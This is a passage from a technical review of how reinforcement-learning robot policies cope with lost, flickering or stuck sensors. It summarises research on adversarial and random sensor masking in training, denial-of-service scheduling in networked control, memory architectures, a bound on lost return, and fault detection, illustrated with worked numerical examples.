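Schott and colleagues describe other rules in their survey. Kos and Song (2017) attack when the agent's estimate of its future return is above a threshold. In the ledge example, this estimate is 8 both at the start and on the ledge, so the rule can't distinguish a loss of 4 from a loss of 54. A 2020 method by Sun and colleagues is closer to the stopping game. The method predicts the agent's future states and actions, estimates the damage from each possible attack and picks the most damaging one.

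### Are losses in a row the worst?

An adversary that can't see the state may have to fix its schedule in advance. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal Denial-of-Service Attack Scheduling With Energy Constraint*, ask when it should block a limited number of measurements to maximise the average estimation error. According to Li and Qin's summary of the result in *Optimal Denial-of-Service Attack Sequence with Energy Constraint Over Lossy Networks* (2018), the error is largest when the blocked measurements are consecutive, wherever the run falls, and smallest when they are spread evenly, provided all the other measurements arrive.

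In *Optimal DoS Attack Scheduling in Wireless Networked Control System*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues prove that an unbroken block also does the most damage to control, for both stable and unstable linear systems with a quadratic penalty. They assume that the controller sees the exact state whenever a reading arrives.

This happens because the error variance grows with each consecutive loss and returns to zero when a reading arrives. Moving a loss from a short run to the end of a longer one therefore replaces a smaller variance with a larger one. For the one-number system with $a=1.2$, the variances after one, two, three and four losses in a row are 1, 2.4, 4.5 and 7.5. The table shows the total variance for different arrangements of four losses.

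| Arrangement of four losses | Summed variance, $a=1.2$ | Summed variance, $a=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| All separate | 4 | 4 |
| Two pairs | 6.9 | 5.3 |
| Three in a row and one separate | 9.0 | 5.7 |
| Four in a row | 15.5 | 7.0 |

In an unstable system, the difference between consecutive and separate losses grows quickly with the number of losses. For $a=1.2$, ten separate losses give a sum of 10, while ten in a row give 255. The difference is smaller if the attacks are unreliable. If each attempt blocks the reading only half the time, four attempts in a row give an expected sum of 3.8, compared with 2 for four separate ones.

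The position of the block doesn't matter here, because the error grows the same way in every state. The agent's actions don't affect the error either, so no precaution can reduce it. On a real robot, both the position and the length of an outage can matter. For example, losing four readings in a row may be harmless in a corridor but disastrous on a ledge.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues also show that the error stays bounded, even in an unstable system, if the attacker has to pause regularly to recharge. Each pause lets an exact reading through and resets the error, which cannot happen after a permanent sensor failure.

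The result changes when readings also go missing by chance. Li and Qin show that the adversary then maximises the average error by placing the block in the middle of the period. Chance losses just before or after the block lengthen the outage, and a block in the middle leaves room for both. Even spacing may also no longer be the least harmful. In a simulation with 40 steps and 18 attacks, each attack had a 70% chance of making the reading go missing. Once the chance of an ordinary loss reached 55%, nine attacks at the very start and nine at the very end did less harm than evenly spaced ones.

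The worst schedule also depends on when accuracy matters. A drone may need an accurate position only when it lands. Qin, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal Denial-of-Service Attack Energy Management over an SINR-Based Network*, show that an adversary trying to maximise the error at the final step should save all its attacks for the end. With $a=1.2$ and no chance losses, blocking the last four readings gives a final variance of 7.5. If the last reading arrives, the final variance is zero, however many earlier readings were blocked.

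An attacker that can find out whether each reading arrived no longer has to fix its schedule in advance. Qin and colleagues let such an attacker adjust the strength of each attack to the current error and the energy it has left. They find the best strategy by working backwards from the last step, as in the ledge example.

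## Is it enough to train with random sensor losses, or must an adversary choose them?

Random losses seem to be enough for a robot with only a few sensors, because each possible loss then comes up often in training. A robot with a hundred inputs can train on random losses and still fail badly when it loses one particular reading. An adversary that picks damaging losses more often can find such weak spots, but it may need many extra episodes to learn which losses are damaging.

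### Training with random masks

Peri and colleagues combine an encoder, the part of the network that condenses the observation for the policy, with a rule for hiding sensors during training.

A small network in the encoder turns each camera image into a list of 512 numbers, and a transformer, a type of network that accepts any number of inputs, combines the lists. If a camera fails, the encoder leaves out its list, so the policy never has to process a black image. Joint sensors and others that give only a few numbers share a single list, with a zero and a failure indicator for any that are missing. An earlier version gave each of these small sensors its own input to the transformer. On a simulated walking task, only one of five training runs with that version succeeded, and none did with two other versions of the transformer.

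The rule for hiding sensors has three steps, which the program repeats whenever it draws a batch of experience to learn from:

1. If there are $M$ sensors, pick a number $n$ between 1 and $M-1$ at random.
2. Pick $n$ of the sensors at random.
3. Hide each of these with probability $p$.

At least one sensor always remains, and each sensor is missing a fraction $p/2$ of the time. With four images and $p=0.5$, the policy would train with no images missing 29% of the time, one missing 46%, two 21% and three 4%.

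The researchers tested this on five simulated tasks in which a robot moves objects or opens furniture. The robot gets a colour image and a depth image from each of two viewpoints. The table gives success rates after one image is lost, averaged over three training runs. Both sets of missing-image results use the new encoder, so they differ only in whether training included random losses.

| Task | Nothing missing, ordinary policy | No random losses in training: average (worst) | Random losses in training: average (worst) |
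|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 100% | 17% (10%) | 86% (80%) |
| Pick up other objects | 83% | 18% (7%) | 79% (75%) |
| Stack cubes | 96% | 15% (2%) | 82% (71%) |
| Open a drawer | 81% | 19% (9%) | 79% (77%) |
| Open a door | 76% | 28% (11%) | 77% (73%) |

After training with random sensor losses, the policies' performance under the worst loss was never more than 11 points below their average across losses, so none of the losses was fatal. Even with three of the four images missing, they kept roughly 70% to 80% of their full performance on average.

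In three of the manipulation tasks, success rates were on average 93% higher with the transformer encoder than with a simpler network trained on the same kind of sensor losses. Ordinary dropout, which switches off random units inside a network, gave much less protection than hiding whole sensors.

The results on walking are similar. For a simulated two-legged robot with seven sensors, the return of a policy not trained for sensor loss was 5 to 20 times lower after the most damaging loss than after the least damaging one. Training with random losses kept the average return high on all four walking and running tasks. A network that predicts the missing reading from the last ten states also helped, but less. On a simulated Cassie robot, its predictions were good for the first 5 to 10 steps and poor by steps 15 to 20, and the robot fell after about 250 steps.

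They then tested the real Cassie with up to four joint sensors missing, one in each shin and one in each tarsus, the segment below the shin. The ordinary policy fell whenever a shin sensor was missing. The policy trained with random losses never fell, even with all four sensors missing. Walking eight feet at the commanded speed should take 9.7 seconds, and this policy took between 7.7 and 9.3 seconds with sensors missing. At its fastest it exceeded the commanded speed by 27%, though the ordinary policy with every sensor working exceeded it by nearly as much. A full turn should take 24 seconds and took 25 to 27. Each figure is the average of only two trials, but the difference between walking and falling is clear.

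These tests leave out some of the hardest losses. In the walking experiments, the researchers never removed a sensor that the robot's low-level motor controller needs. Their method also assumes that the remaining sensors are enough to choose a good action. Within those limits, training took only slightly longer for Cassie (70.1 hours instead of 70) and seven hours longer for stacking cubes (32 instead of 25).

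### Drawing the damaging losses more often

Stahlhofen and colleagues start from the same kind of training but let an adversary change the odds. At first, every feature (each number in the observation) is equally likely to go missing. The algorithm draws one feature for each episode and hides it from start to finish. Every 5,000 steps, it runs test episodes with each feature missing in turn and averages the returns. It then sets the probability of drawing feature $u$ to

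$$p(u)=\frac{1/(\hat v_u-l+\varepsilon)}{\sum_{u'}1/(\hat v_{u'}-l+\varepsilon)}.$$

Here $\hat v_u$ is the average return without feature $u$, and $l$ is a lower bound on the returns, set to 0 in the paper. The tiny number $\varepsilon$ only prevents division by zero.

Suppose there are three features, and the agent's returns when each is missing are 1000, 500 and 100. The inverses are 0.001, 0.002 and 0.01. Dividing each by their sum, 0.013, gives new probabilities of about 8%, 15% and 77%, so the most damaging loss gets ten times as many episodes as the least damaging one. The researchers chose this over always picking the worst loss because they wanted to avoid unstable training and to keep the agent from forgetting how to handle the others.

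*Fault-Aware Robust Control via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes an older method that trains only on the worst case it can find. The method was tested on a three-fingered robot hand that turns a valve. A damaged joint jams and its sensor reads zero, and the policy's input identifies the damaged joints. The policy trained this way still worked with most pairs of damaged joints, while one trained only on an intact hand mostly failed. The paper does not compare the method with training on random damage, so the experiment doesn't show whether the adversary was necessary.

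Stahlhofen and colleagues did make that comparison, on three simulated robots: Hopper with 11 features, Walker with 17 and Ant with 105. They trained each robot five times with the adversary and five times with uniform draws, then measured the return when the most damaging feature was missing. Training with the adversary gave better results on all three robots, and its lead was larger on the robots with more features. On Ant, the uniformly trained policies collapsed when they lost that feature, even though they had trained with that loss. The researchers warn that averaging over all possible losses could hide such a weakness. They give only smoothed curves, with no table of final returns.

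One likely reason for the collapse is that uniform draws waste most of Ant's episodes. According to Gymnasium's documentation for the robot, *Ant*, 27 of its 105 features are positions and velocities, and the other 78 are contact forces on its body parts. Uniform draws therefore hide a single contact force in 74% of episodes. An earlier version of Ant left out all 78 contact forces by default, so the robot can probably walk without them.

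Treating every number as a separate sensor makes this worse. Ant's contact forces come in groups of six, one group for each of 13 body parts. If each group failed together, as the readings of a real force sensor might, Ant would have 40 sensors to lose instead of 105. Peri and colleagues group readings this way, so the 24 numbers their simulated two-legged robot observes count as seven sensors. Part of the adversary's advantage on Ant may come from letting each number fail separately.

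The experiment is also limited to single losses that begin at the first step, so the agent has no reason to learn precautions. The researchers don't report the return with every feature present, so we can't tell how much of their normal performance the policies kept.

### What it costs to find the worst loss

The adversary needs new test episodes for every feature. On Ant, even one episode per feature takes up to 105,000 steps, while training between updates takes 5,000. With the same amount of simulation, uniform training could run for up to 22 times as long. Nobody has tested whether the longer training would close the gap. For a small robot like Hopper, the adversary adds only about two test steps per training step.

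Testing every pair of losses soon becomes impractical. Yang and colleagues use a faster, greedy search, which finds the most damaging single loss, keeps it, and then looks for the loss that does the most additional harm. On Ant this would take about 210 tests instead of 5,460. However, the greedy search can miss the worst pair. If two sensors measure the same thing, losing one may be harmless but losing both may cause the agent to fail, and a search that starts from the worst single loss may never try them together.

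Scoring losses from the training episodes themselves also saves simulation. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Fault Adaptation for Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation Under Runtime Joint Faults*, do this for six kinds of fault in the commands to a robot hand's joints. Every 500 steps, they make the probability of each kind proportional to one minus its recent success rate. If three kinds had success rates of 90%, 50% and 10%, their probabilities would be 7%, 33% and 60%.

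This works less well with many features. In 5,000 steps, Ant completes as few as five episodes, so most of its 105 scores would be out of date. Averaging can also hide a fatal case. Deng and colleagues average each fault's success over four groups of joints, one for each finger. A fault that always ruins the task on one finger but never on the other three would get a success rate of 75%, and training would treat it as fairly easy.

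### Hiding the input that the policy relies on most

A policy's internal workings may also show which sensor loss would hurt performance, without any test episodes. Shikada and colleagues apply this idea, which they call targeted modality dropout, to a two-armed robot that learns from demonstrations. The robot's policy is a transformer that receives camera images, a written instruction and the motor currents, which change when the arms touch something. It gives each piece of input an attention weight when it computes an action.

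At every training step, the method adds up the weights for each of the three inputs. It then hides the input with the largest total from some of the examples in the next step. The chance of hiding it in any one example starts at zero, rises to 60%, and returns to zero before training ends. The training objective also includes an entropy term that favours spreading attention evenly over the three inputs.

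The researchers ran five trials on each of six tasks, such as standing up a bottle or closing a zipper. To test vision loss, they blanked all three cameras with 10% probability each time the policy planned its next few movements.

| Training | Successes with all inputs | Successes with intermittent vision loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Targeted dropout | 15 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
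| Random dropout | 4 of 30 | Not tested |

Targeted dropout clearly helped against vision loss, although the two policies differed on some tasks despite their equal totals. With all inputs available, for example, the ordinary policy closed the zipper in three of five trials and the targeted-dropout policy in none. The test also covered only brief interruptions, so it provides little evidence about a camera that fails permanently.

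Random dropout did worse than the targeted method, but it also lacked the entropy term, which may explain much of the difference. In the targeted method, that term had already spread attention almost evenly before the method hid anything, with 37% on the images, and that share was the same at the end of training. With random dropout, 95% of the attention ended up on the images. Shikada and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of targeting from that of the entropy term.

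Random dropout doesn't usually do this much harm. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025), agents trained with random parts of their input hidden learned more slowly at first on six simulated navigation and driving tasks, but their final scores matched or slightly exceeded those of normally trained agents.

Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran a fairer test of targeting in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained teams of eight units in the video game StarCraft II while hiding the parts of each unit's observation that revealed the most about what its teammates were doing. For comparison, they trained other teams with the same number of parts hidden at random and changed nothing else. When they disabled one unit, teams trained with random masking did better than teams trained without masking, and teams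 trained with targeted masking did best. The targeted method scores each part of the observation only once per unit, which keeps the amount of computation moderate. They also found that attacking too many units at once made it harder for the team to learn.

Both methods measure how informative or influential an input is, not how much return the agent would lose without it. A policy can make little use of a sensor overall and still need it at one critical moment. Test episodes with the sensor missing can reveal this, which is the main argument for running these extra episodes.

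### When the average hides a fatal loss

The ledge example shows how rare a damaging loss must be for training with random losses to fail to protect against it. Suppose the robot has 105 sensors, of which only the position sensor matters, and one sensor fails on the way in each training episode. If $q$ is the share of episodes in which the position sensor fails, the average return is $8-54q$ on the ledge and $5-q$ in the corridor. The ledge is better on average as long as $q$ is below 5.7%. If the failing sensor is chosen uniformly at random, $q$ is about 1%, so the robot learns to take the ledge. Its average return is about 7.5, but its return when the position sensor fails is −46.

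Inverse weighting doesn't necessarily solve this, because its effect depends on the lower bound $l$, which must be below −46 here. With $l=-100$, the position sensor's share rises only to 1.9%, and the robot still takes the ledge. With $l=-50$, the share rises to 12%, and the robot switches to the corridor. Losing the position sensor then lowers the score by only one point, so at the next update its share falls back to about 1% and the ledge looks better again. Averaging each feature's scores over several updates could dampen this cycle.

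A bound that is too high causes a different problem. Ant's return can be negative, because the robot earns 1 point per step for staying upright but can lose up to 4 for using its motors at full power. Stahlhofen and colleagues suggest raising any score below the bound to the bound. With their settings, a feature with such a score would get a weight of 100 million and be missing in almost every episode. The adversary would then behave much like one that always picks the worst loss, which they wanted to avoid.

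Whether a rare but fatal loss should determine the policy depends on what causes failures and how bad they are. In *Marginalizing Corrupted Features*, van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2014) trained programs to recognise handwritten digits in images with randomly deleted pixels. Their best version, which minimises the average error over random deletions, made fewer mistakes at every level of deletion than a 2006 method that prepares for the worst deletions. They conclude that it is better to train for the average. But their test also deleted pixels at random, whereas Stahlhofen and colleagues measured the worst case. In both studies, the method whose training matched the test did better.

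Training for average performance therefore makes sense if sensors fail by chance and the operator can tolerate an occasional bad outcome. Van der Maaten and colleagues point out that the chance of hiding each sensor can then reflect how reliable that sensor is. Targeted training is more useful if an attacker may choose the failure, or if one bad outcome would destroy the robot.

Whether sensor losses are random or chosen by an adversary matters less when few losses are possible. In *Beyond Egocentric Limits* (2025), a four-legged robot has its own sensors and one remote camera, whose signal can drop out. An adversary could choose only when to cut the signal, so random interruptions in training cover the one possible loss. The robot still needs to train with these interruptions to cope well with a lost signal.

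For a robot with many sensors, an engineer could begin with random losses and then test the finished policy once with each sensor missing. This test takes no more computation than one of the adversary's updates. If the policy fails without a particular sensor, training can continue with that sensor missing more often.

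## How far can memory make up for missing sensors?

Memory can replace a lost sensor almost completely if the quantity the sensor measured changes predictably, or if the surviving sensors reveal enough about it. Memory helps much less if the quantity can change unpredictably and no other reading shows the change. Some policies get little benefit from memory because they never learned to use it. The ideal memory is the belief, but computing it requires the transition probabilities, so researchers usually train a network to build its own summary of the past.

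### What past readings can reveal

An agent can work out a lost speed by comparing successive positions, and a lost position by adding up its movements since the last position reading. Only the second method needs a reading from before the failure, because speed alone doesn't show where an object is.

Measurement errors also affect the two cases differently. If position readings arrive $\Delta t$ apart and each has an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the speed estimate has a typical error of $\sqrt2\,\sigma/\Delta t$. For errors of 5 mm and readings 20 milliseconds apart, that is 354 mm per second. Comparing readings 80 milliseconds apart reduces it to 88 mm per second, though the estimate is slightly out of date if the object is speeding up or slowing down. These errors do not build up, because each estimate uses fresh readings. But when the agent works out its position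 by adding up speed readings over time, every error stays in the total. A speed sensor that always reads 1 cm per second too high puts the position off by 60 cm after a minute.

An agent can't use memory to work out an unpredictable event that happened after the sensor failed. For example, an agent that knows where the wall is can work out a hidden puck's new direction after a bounce, but it can't tell from past readings where the puck went if an opponent hit it while it was hidden.

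### Sensors that flicker

Vogt-Lowell and colleagues test memory on the randomly failing sensors from the first section, with one two-state chain for each sensor and another for each group. If a working chain fails with probability $p$ at each step and a failed one recovers with probability $q$, failures and recoveries are equally frequent in the long run. The share of time it works, $\rho$, therefore satisfies $\rho p=(1-\rho)q$, which gives $\rho=q/(p+q)$. In the experiments, $p$ is 0.01 for a single sensor and 0.55 for a group, and $q$ is 0.90 for both. A reading arrives only if both chains are working, so the share of time a sensor is up is

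$$\frac{0.90}{0.91}\times\frac{0.90}{1.45}\approx0.989\times0.621\approx0.61.$$

Nearly all the missing readings come from group failures, and only 1% of these failures last more than two steps. The agent therefore nearly always has a reading only a step or two old.

The researchers compared seven policies, training each for a million steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. One has no memory. Another uses a GRU, a recurrent network that updates a fixed-size list of numbers at every step. Two use state-space models, LRU and LinOSS, which update their memory by a linear rule. The other three use transformers, which can process many past observations at once and give each a different weight.

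With every sensor working, memory made little difference. When sensors failed intermittently, a plain Transformer did best across four simulated robot tasks, with eight training runs each, and kept its returns high. The memoryless policy, the GRU and the state-space models did clearly worse. The paper plots the returns but doesn't give the numbers, so it is hard to tell exactly how much of its nominal return the Transformer kept.

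Vogt-Lowell and colleagues suggest that recurrent networks and state-space models depend on a regular stream of inputs, so missing readings disrupt their memory. A transformer can instead give more weight to the readings that did arrive. One of the transformers, UniTS, did poorly in every setting. It processes each sensor's history separately before combining them, which may make it harder to infer one joint's missing angle from the movements of the others.

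This ranking may not hold for other tasks. Smirnov and Gu (2025), in *RLBenchNet*, removed all velocity readings from two simulated control tasks. In balancing a pole on a cart, a GRU quickly reached the maximum score, while a transformer learned more slowly and scored lower. In landing a spacecraft, the transformer did best and the GRU levelled off early. A simple network that received the last four observations did well on both, as expected if the main challenge is to work out speeds from positions. However, neither this network nor the GRU learned anything useful on a maze task that required much longer memory.

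Small design choices can also make a recurrent network look worse than it is. *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* (Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov, 2021) found that a recurrent agent learns less well when its policy and the network that estimates its returns share one memory. With separate memories and other careful choices, the recurrent agent beat more specialised methods in 18 of 21 environments.

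### A bound on the lost return

Vogt-Lowell and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the return a policy loses when its sensors flicker. The proof first bounds the loss at a single time step. Let $h_i$ be the rescaled reading of sensor $i$, which the mask replaces with zero when the sensor drops out. Losing the reading changes the policy's input by $|h_i|$. If the policy's action changes by at most $L_\pi$ per unit of input, and the expected return changes by at most $L_Q$ per unit of action, the loss at that step is at most $L_QL_\pi$ times the sum of $|h_i|$ over the missing sensors.

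Let $\rho_i$ be the share of time that sensor $i$ works and $\bar h_i$ the average of $|h_i|$. Adding up the discounted losses over all steps gives an average total of at most

$$\frac{L_QL_\pi}{1-\gamma}\sum_i(1-\rho_i)\,\bar h_i.$$

The limit on the average loss therefore grows with each sensor's downtime and with how sharply the policy reacts to its input. Halving either one halves the limit. But a policy that reacts less sharply isn't necessarily better. One that ignores its sensors has $L_\pi=0$ and loses nothing when they fail, though it may perform badly even when they work.

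A single run can be unluckier than the average, so the bound adds a second term,

$$C_{\max}\Big[\sqrt{\frac{2m}{1-\gamma^2}\ln\frac2\delta}+\frac43\,m\ln\frac2\delta\Big].$$

Here $C_{\max}$ is the largest possible loss in one step, and $1-\delta$ is the desired confidence. The mixing time $m$ is roughly the number of steps after which the condition of the robot and its sensors no longer depends much on their initial condition. Long outages make $m$ larger because one failure affects many steps in a row.

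At $\gamma=0.99$ and 95% confidence, $\ln(2/\delta)$ is 3.69, and this term equals

$$C_{\max}\big(19.3\sqrt m+4.9\,m\big).$$

The loss at each step is at most $C_{\max}$, so the total loss can never exceed $C_{\max}/(1-\gamma)=100\,C_{\max}$. With a mixing time of 8 steps, the extra term in the bound is $94\,C_{\max}$, just below this limit. With 9 steps it is $102\,C_{\max}$, so the bound is no help. The bound also includes the average loss, so the mixing time must be even shorter for the whole bound to be useful.

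The failures in the experiments mix within about two steps, but the mixing time also covers the robot's own movements, which probably take longer to mix. The traffic sensor in the first section has outages that last 200 steps on average, so its failures alone take about 200 steps to mix, and the extra term is far above the cap.

The bound also assumes that failures are independent of the state. Suppose a thermometer's rescaled reading is usually 0.1 but rises to 5 during the hottest 2% of the time. If the thermometer fails at random 2% of the time, the average size of the missing reading, counting zero when nothing is missing, is about 0.004. If it fails exactly during the hottest 2%, the average is 0.1, about 25 times as much.

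The bound therefore doesn't apply to an adversary that picks the moment of failure. In the ledge example, such an adversary waits until the robot is on the ledge. Memory can't help there, because no policy can get a post-failure value better than −46. The ledge also makes $L_Q$ very large, because a slightly different action can turn a return of 8 into one of −100.

The bound covers only a policy that reacts to the current masked observation. It doesn't measure the benefit of memory, so it also doesn't explain why the Transformer did better than the other policies.

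### A puck that disappears

Longer gaps are a harder test of memory. Fan and Obst (2026), in *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy for Robot Air Hockey*, hid the puck from a simulated robot arm defending its goal. The arm chose an action every 20 milliseconds. It saw the puck for the first five steps, and then the puck's position read zero for up to 500 milliseconds. The observation never included the puck's speed.

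Many of the shots came in pairs. Both pucks in a pair were at almost the same place when tracking failed, but they had come from different directions and were heading for opposite sides of the goal. The arm could not move while the puck was visible, so its position held no information about the puck's direction. A policy without memory or randomness must react the same way to both shots at first, so it can be right about only one.

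The researchers trained an agent with a world model, a network that learns to predict what happens next and carries a memory from step to step. The agent saved 99.6% of shots when the puck was always visible and 96.9% when it was hidden for 400 milliseconds. The save rate of a policy without memory fell from 90.7% to 33.3% under the same change. In a separate run, the researchers erased the agent's memory at the moment tracking failed, and its save rate fell from 96.0% to 50.2%, which is direct evidence that the agent depended on what it had stored before the failure.

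They then trained smaller policies to copy this agent. The table gives their save rates, averaged over five training runs.

| Memory | Puck hidden for 400 ms | Puck hidden for 500 ms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4% | 42.0% |
| Last ten observations of the puck | 86.0% | 85.6% |
| Recurrent (five versions) | 97.8–98.8% | 94.0–95.9% |

Ten observations cover about 200 milliseconds, so in these tests every real sighting of the puck had dropped out of that window before the blackout ended. The policy with memory still did far better than the one without, possibly because the arm had already started moving to the correct side, so its position partly indicated where the puck was going. Fan and Obst note that their tests can't confirm this.

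The simplest recurrent memory was enough for the agent to save 98.3% of shots, compared with 97.8% for a GRU whose memory has more than eight times as many adjustable parameters. The simpler memory is linear and holds 64 numbers. At every step, each number is multiplied by its own fixed factor between −1 and 1, and then new input is added. Factors close to 1 preserve information for a long time. Training began with timescales from 40 milliseconds to 2 seconds, and a number with a 2-second timescale still holds about 82% of its original content after 400 milliseconds.

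The linear memory also worked with inaccurate readings. When the researchers added random errors of 5 mm to the visible puck positions, without retraining, it saved 98.5% of shots with the puck hidden for 400 milliseconds, while the GRU saved 92.9%. Estimating speed from only the first and last of the five visible positions would give an error of about 88 mm per second, or 35 mm over the blackout. The policy may have needed only to move in the right direction, since an error of that size is unlikely to change which side of the goal the puck seems to be heading for.

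These results depend on the puck's motion being easy to predict. A walking robot moves much less regularly, and the network that Peri and colleagues trained to fill in its missing readings was already poor after 15 to 20 steps, about the length of the 400-millisecond blackout here. Fan and Obst expect a linear memory to be insufficient when the hidden object can change its behaviour unseen, for example through contact with something. A more complex memory could handle the predictable part of such changes, but not an opponent's free choice. Even with the puck, on the harder shots outside the matched pairs, the linear memory's save rate fell from 91.6% to 71.1% as the blackout grew from 400 to 500 milliseconds, although there were only 45 such shots.

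### Memory that the policy does not use

A policy with memory may not learn to use it. *SmoLSTM* (2026) describes this problem in robot policies that learn from demonstrations. The current images are usually enough to predict the demonstrator's next action, so training can quickly reduce the error without using the memory. *SmoLSTM* therefore removes the whole observation at 15% of training steps, chosen at random, so that the policy must act from memory alone at those steps. It also trains the network to predict what the scene will look like 5 and 10 steps later, a second task that favors storing useful information.

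In *MEMBOT*, Noronha and Liang (2025) train the memory before the policy. They first use recorded demonstrations of several robot-arm tasks to train a network to use its memory to predict the demonstrator's action and reconstruct the observation. They then train a policy for each task by reinforcement learning while continuing to adjust the memory. In the tests, the whole observation goes missing at random, independently at each step. The table compares the state-space version of MEMBOT with a policy that has no memory.

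| Task | Observations that arrive | Success with memory | Success without memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slide a plate | 100% | 95% | 46% |
| | 80% | 45% | 24% |
| | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| Press a handle | 100% | 82% | 39% |
| | 80% | 62% | 20% |
| | 50% | 7% | 1% |
| Close a drawer | 100% | 54% | 64% |
| | 80% | 58% | 55% |
| | 50% | 62% | 37% |

Noronha and Liang conclude that their method keeps 65% to 80% of its peak performance when half the observations are missing, but their figures support this only for the drawer task. On the other two tasks, the policy with memory kept less than a tenth of its success rate. It beat the memoryless policy by a wide margin when 80% of observations arrived, but it was already about twice as successful when none were missing. On the plate task, both policies lost about half of their success rate when 80% of observations arrived, so memory improved the policy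 overall without making it more robust to moderate losses.

These failures probably reflect the training more than the limits of memory. When half the observations go missing independently, a gap lasts only two steps on average, and the air-hockey policies coped with gaps ten times as long. The researchers trained for only 100,000 steps per task and acknowledge that this may have been too few. Reconstructing observations raised success by at most 1.6 percentage points in a test with another type of memory.

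When a policy with memory still works well after losing a sensor, the memory may not be the reason. In the simulated maze task in *From Pixels to Cooperation* (Akin, Sethi and colleagues, 2025), one agent sees the walls, another hears the target, and both must reach it. The agents share a world model that combines their inputs. When the researchers replaced the sound with zeros at half the steps, the success rate fell only from 91.4% to 85.2%, while that of a simpler version fell from 82.1% to 30.9%.

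The 54-point gap between the full model and the simpler version under sound loss is evidence for how the full model weights its inputs, and does not show how much the memory contributed. Akin and colleagues credit the world model's ability to carry a belief forward while the sound is missing, though both versions have the same recurrent memory. The simpler version joins the inputs into one long list, while the full model gives each agent's input a weight that can change from step to step. World models can also help an agent notice bad readings. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, the agent can fall back on the model's prediction when an image looks wrong.

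### Sensors that are missing from the start

After a permanent failure, old readings from the lost sensor gradually become useless, and the agent must rely on the history of the surviving sensors. Training an agent without the sensor from the start shows how much that history can provide. *Success in Humanoid Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observation* does this with a simulated humanoid whose full observation has 348 numbers: 22 positions, 101 velocities, 130 values for mass and inertia, and 95 forces. The policy network processes a fixed number of past observations together. The researchers never removed the positions, because they expected the agent to learn little without them.

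The table gives the average return over the last quarter of training. A standard agent with full observation and no memory scored 4,092 after one million training steps.

| Removed readings | After 1 million steps | After 3 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity | 3,658 | 4,573 |
| Force | 5,017 | 5,776 |
| Mass and force | 4,537 | 5,176 |
| Velocity and mass | 975 | 2,978 |
| Velocity and force | 1,382 | 1,309 |

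Without velocities, the agent got 89% of the standard agent's return after the same amount of training. It overtook the standard agent only after three times as much training, but the researchers didn't train the standard agent for that long. A recurrent agent based on the method of Ni and colleagues scored only 1,189 without velocities, although the method had done well on many simpler tasks.

The agent's failure without velocity and force is harder to explain. The researchers suggest that the remaining readings don't contain enough information about how the body is moving. But the agent still sees the joint positions at every step, and it should be able to work out most of the missing velocities by comparing successive positions, even without the forces. Its difficulty may therefore be in learning to use the history. The results without velocity and mass give some support to this, because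 the return tripled with longer training even though the agent received no new kind of reading. Without velocity and force, however, longer training brought no improvement, so more training alone may not be enough.

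## What if the agent does not know that a sensor has failed?

Without a failure indicator, an agent acts on false readings until it has enough evidence to reject them. Much of the work on masking assumes that something else has already detected the fault. If nothing has, the agent gets a false reading in place of a true one. As the example with one blocked route showed, this can lower the worst-case return of even the best policy.

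A stuck or zeroed reading usually lies within the sensor's normal range, so it looks valid on its own. The agent can notice the fault only if the reading conflicts with its other sensors or with its own predictions. A policy trained without faults may ignore such conflicts. Suh and colleagues compared robot-arm policies with and without readings of the arm's position. When the scene camera went black, the position readings raised success by 10.6 points for π0.5 and 12.0 points for GR00T. When the camera image froze, they raised it by only 1.4 and 6.6 points, even though the changing position readings of a moving arm conflict with a frozen image.

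### How long it takes to notice

Let $p_t$ be the probability that the sensor is stuck, given everything the agent has observed up to step $t$. If a working sensor sticks with probability $h$ at each step and never recovers, the probability just before the next reading is

$$p'_t=p_{t-1}+h\,(1-p_{t-1}).$$

Bayes' rule then takes the new reading $o_t$ into account:

$$p_t=\frac{p'_t\,f(o_t)}{p'_t\,f(o_t)+(1-p'_t)\,g(o_t)}.$$

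Here $f(o_t)$ is the probability that a stuck sensor would give this reading, and $g(o_t)$ is the probability that a healthy one would. The agent gets $g$ from its predictions and its other sensors.

In this made-up example, the sensor sticks with probability 0.001 per step, and a stuck sensor always repeats its last reading. A healthy sensor rounds coarsely, so it repeats its last reading half the time, independently at each step. Each repeat roughly doubles the odds that the sensor is stuck, and a changed reading proves that it is not. The table shows what happens if the agent raises an alarm after a given number of repeats in a row. The last column assumes 50 steps per second.

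| Repeats before the alarm | Probability that the sensor is stuck | Average time to a false alarm if it never fails |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.9% | 1.2 seconds |
| 10 | 67% | 41 seconds |
| 15 | 98.5% | 22 minutes |
| 20 | 99.95% | 12 hours |

Each extra step of delay roughly doubles the time between false alarms, but the state can drift far during the delay. If the sensor in the one-number system with $a=1.2$ sticks at 1, the average state reaches −25 after ten steps.

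How sure the agent should be that a sensor has failed before it reacts depends on how bad each mistake would be. In the ledge example, the corridor is better on average if there is more than a 5.7% chance that the position sensor has already failed unnoticed, the same threshold as for a failure on the way. With the numbers above, the robot should choose the corridor after five repeats, even though the sensor is still 94% likely to be working.

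The robot can also make a fault easier to detect by moving. If it moves fast enough that a healthy sensor repeats its reading only 10% of the time, five repeats raise the probability of a fault to 99%, and false alarms come every 37 minutes instead of every 1.2 seconds. If it stands still, a healthy sensor also repeats its reading every time, so waiting doesn't help the robot detect a fault.

### Detectors for trained agents

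*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. Each fault began at step 166 of a 500-step episode. When readings dropped to zero at random, a detector that summarises the most recent readings raised an alarm after 0.9 steps on average.

Out-of-date readings were much harder to detect, because each of them had been correct a few steps earlier. The detector that best separated them from normal readings hardly ever raised an alarm, taking an average of 323 of the remaining 334 steps to do so. With a threshold low enough to catch 95% of the out-of-date readings, it would also have flagged 85% of the normal ones.

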